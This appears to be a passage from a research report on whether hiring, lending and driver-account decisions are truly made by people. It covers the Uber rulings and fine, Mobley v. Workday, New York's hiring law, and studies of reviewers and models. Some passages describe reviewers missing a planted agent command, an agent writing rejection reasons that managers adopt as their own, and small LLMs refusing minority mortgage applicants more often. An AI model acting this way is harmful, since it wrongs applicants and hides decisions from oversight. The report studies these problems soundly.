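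The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some support for more informative screens, but there is less support for training. In the Washington study, people who took a test of unconscious bias before screening CVs shifted their choices by about 13 percent in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases. The professionals had asked for such feedback, but the experiment did not test it.

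Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment paid more attention when the AI was weaker. This seems to favor using a weaker AI, but an employer would have trouble explaining to a candidate why it chose an agent that misreads more CVs.

The study with 1,053 testers showed that planting known errors works well as a measurement. It could not show whether planted errors make reviewers more careful, because each tester met only one planted command. The employer could add invented applicants whose CVs contain a certificate that the agent's notes list as missing, but these must never take a real candidate's place. A handful is too few, because a manager who catches nine of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose such tests for banks, along with analysis of approval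 logs. They want staff protected from punitive use of these methods, and they leave open whether the tests predict how reviewers handle unusual cases in real work.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent in the share of testers who caught the command over a long session is the best argument here for limiting caseloads. It is only indirect evidence, because nobody assigned the testers to lighter or heavier workloads. A limit also would not have helped the 83 percent who missed the command early on. If an employer capped the manager at 40 CVs a day, at three minutes each, the manager would need two hours a day for ten working days to get through 400. The employer would have to choose the cap by testing its own managers, since the effect of reviewing 50 requests to run a command is a poor guide to the effect of reading 50 CVs.

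## Fines, court cases and audits of systems in use

An employer can test its own managers in advance by hiding proposals or planting errors. Courts and regulators usually get involved years later, after somebody has lost an account, a job or a credit card, and have to work out from the surviving records whether a person made the decision. The longest of these disputes, over Uber's drivers, has led to a ruling on a human review that Uber said had taken place, and a very large fine for decisions that, according to the regulator, involved no human.

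### The drivers Uber accused of fraud

Uber closed the accounts of three drivers in the UK and one in Portugal after concluding that they had committed fraud. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reports that the four sued in Amsterdam with support from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. They argued that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR by dismissing them automatically.

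Uber described a two-stage process in which software applied dozens of rules to find possible fraud and a specialised team then investigated. The team closed an account only if two of its members agreed, and internal protocols called for them to consider facts the software did not have. On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than one manager confirming an agent's rejections.

In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and found "meaningful human intervention" (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). EU Law Analysis (2021) notes that Dutch civil courts can treat a party's statement as established if the other side does not contest it. The drivers would have struggled to contest Uber's account because they had never seen the work it described.

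On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber's messages to them did not specify what they were alleged to have done. Fountain Court Chambers quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act".

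The fourth driver lost because the court considered an interview enough to make real human involvement plausible. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. Uber had described the same software and the same two-person rule for all four drivers, so the general procedure did not settle any of the cases. Similarly, an employer could not use a manager's interview with candidate 87 as evidence of how the manager rejected candidate 212.

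The court found that Uber had not shown what its employees did with the three files, but it did not establish that they had failed to look at them. Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from how much explanation each court demanded. An interview is also imperfect evidence, since the interviewer may already have decided.

The same court ruled that day on two related cases, in which six drivers sued Uber and three sued Ola, another ride-hailing company, for information about the software that managed their work. The court treated several of the software's functions as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and estimating the probability of fraud. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and their relative weight in general terms. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.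 Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to this information to solely automated decisions, since software may play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling entitling the drivers to explanations, and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

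### Uber's fine of 824,990,000 euros

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a separate complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

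The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had deactivated accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and either temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

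Uber disputes important parts of this. It told Sterling, for *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

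The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for suspension, so it excludes the fraud suspensions and most of the period. The authority has not published a total. Uber's argument about duration is somewhat persuasive for a suspension that lasted an hour, which may not have affected the driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. It is much less persuasive for a driver who lost a week's income, and it does not rebut the finding that nobody reviewed the suspensions beforehand.

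*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about 44.5 billion euros. The legal maximum is 4 percent of turnover, or about 1.78 billion euros, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, so the amount reveals little about how serious the authority considered each decision.

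The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026 that Uber had stopped the violations and had appealed, and that no court had given a final judgment. The Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation.

If the courts uphold the decision, organisations in the EU will have to examine their temporary measures as well as their final ones. A lender's agent that freezes a credit line while it checks for fraud acts much as Uber's software did. The lender has a good reason to let the agent act first, because the money may be gone before a person can review the case. But the customer may need the credit that night, and a policy that requires a person only for closing an account would leave the freeze to the agent.

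### Credit cards refused in Hamburg

On 30 September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of 492,000 euros against an unnamed financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, without human intervention. When the customers asked why, the company did not explain the decisions adequately. The authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

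The fine was for the poor explanations, so it only weakly supports a rule that a person must decide credit card applications. A lender with a valid exception under Article 22 could keep the automated refusals and improve its letters, though it would still have to offer human intervention to customers who asked for it.

The customers' good credit may also help explain why the authority heard about them. Someone who has always paid on time is likely to question a refusal, while someone with one missed payment may assume it was deserved, even if the software misread the file. Complaints therefore tend to reveal the errors most obvious to applicants, and a lender that fixes only those may leave many others uncorrected.

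### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case rests on a claim of discrimination rather than a right to a human decision. Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected more than 100 of his applications, and that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

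In July 2024 the court allowed the main discrimination claims to continue. It reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone to whom they had delegated part of their work, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software helped decide whom to reject. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that nobody read the application. A manager could have made the decision in the afternoon and software could have sent the letter at night. A record of when the manager opened the file and chose an outcome would distinguish this from a decision made entirely by software. If the rejection came within an hour of an application submitted at that time of night, a manager would have had to review it during that hour.

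In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that its customers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 the court extended the action to people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. The court did not decide in either order whether the tools discriminated or how many of the rejected applications a person had considered.

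Mobley can win without showing that software acted alone, because a biased recommendation can cause unlawful discrimination even if a manager approves it. A fully automated rejection may be lawful under American discrimination law if the tool treats protected groups fairly. The court may therefore decide much about who is liable for screening software without looking closely at the quality of human review.

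### New York City's hiring law

New York City has regulated hiring tools since July 2023 under Local Law 144. Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering a tool only if its output is the only factor, weighs more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

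Employers apply this test to themselves. An employer that believes its managers give the score less weight than the interview can conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates.

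These figures can't give a compliance rate, because an employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its managers keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell compliance from violation.

The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Candidates are unlikely to know about a tool, and so to complain about it, if the employer has privately decided that it need not disclose it. Colorado's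 presumption of influence avoids this problem in principle, because the employer needs evidence to escape the duties.

### Two recruitment platforms under test

Outside investigators can also test the software directly. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and it published the results in July. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the researchers created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each applied with two CVs, a plain one and one written by ChatGPT.

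Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that identical applications received different scores. On Talenteria, the same plain CV for the legal job scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. On Manatal, only eight of ten identical technologist applications received a 28 percent match. A ChatGPT-written CV for that job scored 55 percent on one submission and 78 percent on another. The ChatGPT versions also scored higher than the plain ones, even though one ChatGPT version had a placeholder instead of the applicant's degree.

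The variation could change an outcome, because Talenteria let recruiters set score ranges that would send candidates to folders for rejection, interview or offer. The researchers set the rejection range below 6, and identical CVs for the legal job fell on both sides of that cutoff. The sorting was also unreliable. Two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 went to the rejection folder, but others with the same score did not.

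Talenteria also offered an AI interviewer. The researchers gave it scripted answers over 16 sessions, and the same answers for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0. At the time, recruiters could watch the recording and reach a different result by moving the candidate to another folder, but they could not change the score. A second recruiter who opened the file later would still have seen the low score, with no sign that a colleague had disagreed with it.

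Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since adopted newer AI models, changed its scoring and let recruiters override scores. It said employers should not base a decision solely on the product, and that human recruiters also judge the same CV differently. That last point is fair, and the researchers did not measure how consistent recruiters would have been. Manatal did not respond.

The tests used free trials, two platforms and CVs from two people, so they can't establish how often hiring software behaves this way. They also didn't include observations of real recruiters. But employers can run a similar check inexpensively by submitting one CV ten times. If the score varies by more than a point, a manager who rejects a candidate for scoring 5.8 against a pass mark of 6 is relying on random variation.

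### The UK regulator and the 2027 enforcement action

The UK's regulator has looked at both the suppliers of AI recruitment tools and the employers that use them, starting with audits of suppliers. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026) reports that the audits found suppliers repeatedly trying to pass legal duties on to employers by classifying themselves as *processors*, companies that handle data only on a customer's instructions. The contracts were often vague or incomplete.

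The ICO then examined 37 employers and concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated decisions. Employers that did not realise this had not set up the required safeguards, but the ICO found that many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and involving a person, which they could adapt. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the end of March.

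The ICO states that its work with employers was neither an audit nor an investigation. The ICO examined how companies organised hiring but did not follow what happened to candidates, so its work can't show how many suitable people missed out on an interview.

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action. The Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* specifies that the action will cover automated tools for screening candidates, including those that use AI. National authorities will join voluntarily, and the action will start during 2027.

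The participating authorities will examine the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and the related right of access. The results will depend on how many authorities take part and whether they inspect files or only send questionnaires. An employer may sincerely describe in a questionnaire a review that its managers don't carry out.

### Evidence that a person decided

Investigators have asked for several kinds of evidence, and an employer can fake or misread most of them if it relies on one alone.

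| Evidence | Who has relied on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A specific account of the reviewer's work | The Amsterdam appeal court, which found Uber's too general | Whether somebody composed it afterwards |
| Contact with the person beforehand | The same court, in the fourth driver's case | Whether the reviewer had already decided |
| Authority to change the result | The ICO and Colorado's rules | Whether the reviewer ever uses it |
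| Time spent on the case | Colorado's rules | Whether the reviewer was reading |
| Disagreement with the software | Colorado's rules | Whether the reviewer disagreed for a good reason |
| Attention to low scorers | The ICO | Whether the reviewer looked for anything beyond the score |

Some employers have managers or psychologists help design the scoring model. The ICO does not count this as human involvement in the later decisions either, because the designers finish their work before anyone applies. An employer could therefore spend months calibrating its agent with its best recruiters and still have no evidence that a person rejected a particular candidate.

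The most persuasive records concern an individual case and date from the time of the decision. Uber's protocols showed only what its employees were supposed to do. Investigators can also use logs of when managers open files and record decisions to prove that nobody really decided, for example by showing that a manager rejected 340 people in six minutes. Some employers may therefore be reluctant to keep such logs.

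Enforcement also covers only some of the decisions, and it comes late. The Uber case began with drivers who knew they had lost their accounts, whereas rejected job applicants often never learn what part software played. The fine came four years after the conduct ended. Privacy International published its tests within six months, and even by then the product had changed.

Most of these cases involve software that detects fraud, calculates a score or sorts candidates. None of the published accounts describes an agent that reads a file, writes to the applicant and carries out the refusal through tools. Such an agent could make some of the established evidence of human involvement much less reliable. It could draft a specific, convincing reason for each of 380 rejections, and a manager could save those reasons as their own. It could also interview every candidate by video. The fourth Uber driver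 lost because an interview made human involvement plausible, but an employer that uses AI interviewers would have to show that a person conducted the interview.

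## Arguments, surveys and field data on keeping these decisions human

An employer may have a manager spend 20 hours reading 400 applications, and more time keeping records to show that the manager read them. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether people decide better than software, which researchers can measure. It also depends on whether the employer owes each applicant a human decision even if software would decide better.

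### The case for a human decision

Rules and statistics describe groups, and an individual may not fit them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this concern to Aristotle and identifies the remedy in German law as *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. This means judging each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. For example, a manager can decide that the usual worry about employment gaps doesn't apply to a candidate who has a two-year gap because a parent was dying.

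Critics can answer that managers generalise too, since a manager who distrusts employment gaps has usually learned to from earlier employees. Language models have also weakened part of the argument, because an agent can read about the parent's illness in the cover letter, whereas a traditional scoring formula had no field for it. Binns's claim is about judgment as well as information, so this reply does not refute it, but the claim is hard to test.

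A person who rejects someone can also be held accountable for the decision. A rejected job candidate can ask the manager for reasons, and the employer can discipline a manager who had none. Critics reply that the employer is responsible whoever decides, as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. The employer's responsibility is enough for a candidate who wants compensation, but less satisfactory for one who wants somebody to have thought about the case before refusing.

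Applicants can be allowed to contest a refusal even if no human made it, which weakens the chance to contest as a reason for reserving the decision for humans. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in job advertisements any use of AI to assess applicants. In Wilson's *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?* (2026), the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky says disclosure doesn't help someone the software has misjudged. He wants the AI tool to explain why a candidate seems unsuitable and let them respond before the decision is final. An employer could do that without having a person decide first. Many laws also treat contesting as a separate safeguard. Of 19 policies on solely automated decisions that Green reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), 12 include a right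 to human intervention.

Human decisions also protect applicants from a single error repeated thousands of times. If ten employers use the same model, one mistake can lead all ten to reject an applicant, whereas with ten different managers, an applicant whom one undervalues may still impress another. The counterargument is that a fault in one model is easier to find and correct than ten managers' separate prejudices, provided somebody tests the model and the employers act on the results.

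### The case for letting software decide

One argument against reserving these decisions for humans is that people are inconsistent and some are biased. A manager may judge the same CV differently before and after lunch. Supporters of human decision-making reply that software often learns from human decisions and can repeat their biases more consistently. Both claims can be tested, and the results could differ between car loans and job interviews.

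Review also takes time that applicants may not have. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese lender where a loan officer meets each applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding. At that rate, 1,000 applications take 500 hours. A shopkeeper who needs stock this week may prefer a quick refusal to a careful one next month. Supporters of human review can fairly point out that a wrongful refusal usually harms an applicant more than a delay does, and that the lender bears most of the cost of the officers.

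The hardest objection to answer is that nominal human review can shift blame from the employer to the reviewer. An employer whose manager confirms 380 rejections in a morning can describe every one as a human decision. If a rejection turns out to be discriminatory, the employer can point to the manager, who had only seconds for each file. A rejected candidate may also lose the explanation that the law gives people after a solely automated decision. An openly automated system with a good appeal process could therefore treat the candidate better than a nominal reviewer would. Supporters reply that this is a reason to insist on real review. That is sound in principle, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that many employers would struggle to achieve it.

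### An AI interviews and people hire

In a field experiment in the Philippines, an AI conducted some of the job interviews, but people decided whom to hire. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European clients. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible. Each eligible applicant was randomly given a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would decide. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a standardised test, then decided whether to offer a job.

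| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer (13,557 applicants) | AI interviewer (40,103 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Offers rose by 12 percent and the number of people still employed after a month by 17 percent. The company's recruiters had not expected these increases, and 48 percent of those surveyed had predicted lower retention. The agent covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, against 5.5, which may have given recruiters more information to judge. In the paper's 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

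The experiment is good evidence that an agent can prepare a hiring decision well. It can't show whether people or software decide better, because people made the decisions in every group. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and the only other interviews they reviewed were their own, so some of the difference may come from judging an interview they had not led. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

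The result may not apply to an employer with 20 interview places. The company made an offer to anyone who met its standard and matched an opening, so one applicant's success rarely kept another from getting a job. Software also made some of the decisions, because it had already screened out remote applicants whose online forms contained too little detail. The savings may also be smaller than they look. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones.

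### Defaults on human and automated loans

Lending is easier to study, because it eventually becomes clear whether a borrower repays. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised comparison of car loans, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than those underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. This is evidence against the common advice to automate easy cases and send difficult ones to a person.

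The advantage may depend on stable conditions. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared American car loans on either side of credit-score thresholds at which lenders switched between human and automated underwriting. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two performed alike. Afterwards, the automated loans defaulted more often. Human underwriters had started approving smaller loans with shorter terms, while the models still relied on data from before the pandemic. At fully automated lenders, the extra defaults were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores.

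This is evidence for the worry about repeated errors, although the models erred by lending too much, while a job applicant fears being wrongly rejected. Khoei also found that lenders using both methods moved only a few more loans to human review during the crisis, because they could not quickly find more underwriters. A lender that plans to return to human review when its model fails therefore has to keep enough underwriters employed beforehand.

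A person who decides with a model's advice may do better than the model alone. The lender in Chen and colleagues' study automated all its decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back to make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. On the loans approved in 2024, the officers' terms earned more on average than the AI's terms would have. The officers added more value when they recorded information the model lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help. They added less at peak hours, around holidays, or when they came from the borrower's home town. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether the officers refused the right people.

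*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (Arizona State University, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu that examined refusals. Loan officers who could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation did not overrule it much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. Human review reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, but too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. These results support showing officers these factors, though doing so makes their judgment less independent.

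### Disparities between groups

Lenders refused about 18 percent of Black applicants for American mortgages in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data to separate the lenders' decisions from the recommendations of government underwriting software that could not use race or neighbourhood. The software also approved minority applicants less often, mainly because they had lower credit scores and more debt. After accounting for its recommendations and the applicants' recorded finances, the study found an unexplained gap of about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A similar study of the early 1990s had found about 8 points. Unrecorded financial differences probably explain part of this gap, so biased lenders may add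 little to the overall gap in refusals today.

Other comparisons favour automation more clearly. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* found no gap in rejections at algorithmic lenders in data from 2009 to 2015, whereas lenders who dealt with people face to face turned down minority borrowers about 6 percent more often than similar borrowers from outside those groups. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that banks lent more to Black-owned firms under a pandemic relief programme after they automated their loan processing. Lenders bore no credit risk in that programme, so the result is more about access and processing than about judging who will repay.

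None of this shows that an agent built on a language model would be fair. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four small open models matched versions of real mortgage applications, set in either a mostly white neighbourhood or a minority one. Three of the four refused the minority versions significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of applications placed in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 percent of the same applications placed in white ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no difference. Larger and newer models may do better, but a lender can't rely on the record of the government software, which was never given the neighbourhood.

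Greater accuracy does not always reduce disparity. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a lender whose risk model did not use race or gender. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, so the model had underestimated their risk. A model that used race would predict defaults more accurately, but would lower the approval rate for Black borrowers by more than 3 percentage points. Choosing between the two models is a moral and legal decision, even though the audit can measure both effects.

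### What applicants and the public want

Most people say they don't want AI to make these decisions, although the results depend on the question. In a 2023 Pew survey of Americans, 71 percent opposed using AI to make a final hiring choice and 7 percent favoured it (Tech Brew, 2023). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that only 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call. In Britain, 64 percent told the pollster YouGov that it was unacceptable for employers to use AI to narrow down applications (The Global Recruiter, *Majority think AI job sift is 'unacceptable'*, 2026).

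YouGov (2026) also asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions". About 32 percent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 56 percent answered "not much" or "not at all". None of these questions included information on how often a human manager would be wrong or biased.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, made people weigh having a human decide against accuracy. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked, "Which system would you prefer to be evaluated by?" The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what safeguards they offered.

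| Change to the system | Increase in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A person decides among those who pass AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A person reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
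| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

The job seekers cared far more about having a person decide than about a bias audit, which New York City requires. But they hardly distinguished between a person who reviews every applicant and one who reviews only those the AI lets through, though that difference can determine whether someone is hired. They may not have noticed that in the second arrangement the AI rejects some applicants without any person reviewing them.

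The choices were hypothetical and people gave up nothing by choosing safeguards, so they might accept fewer safeguards to get an answer sooner. Actual job applications don't show whether people approve of AI hiring either, because some respondents who doubted its legitimacy still intended to apply to employers that used it.

There is little evidence that experience changes these attitudes. Wang and colleagues found only limited signs that people AI had already evaluated felt differently about human involvement. In the Philippine experiment, 78 percent of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, and those interviewed by AI were about as willing to recommend the company as those interviewed by a person. The applicants knew that a person would make the hiring decision, however, so their choice does not show that they would accept AI making it. Human Resources Director's *AI in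 hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that job seekers would accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules, based on a survey of 2,832 of them by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. No study here followed the same people before and after an AI had rejected them.

### Questions that data cannot settle

Studies cannot settle whether an employer owes anyone a human decision, though better ones could show whether an agent or a manager wrongly rejects more people, which groups lose out, and what each method costs. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European law had embraced such a right, and American law was moving towards one, before any jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

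Wang and colleagues found that people valued being able to appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. If they valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. This suggests that people care about being able to appeal for its own sake, though they may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system with so many errors. Even a clear preference would not prove a right, and a person could have a right that most people wouldn't use.

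In the same experiment, having a human decision-maker affected job seekers' choices about as much as reducing wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent. If an employer with 100 qualified applicants had to choose between the two, keeping the decision human would mean wrongly rejecting 20 more of them. A survey of applicants' average preferences can't determine whether that would be fair to those 20.
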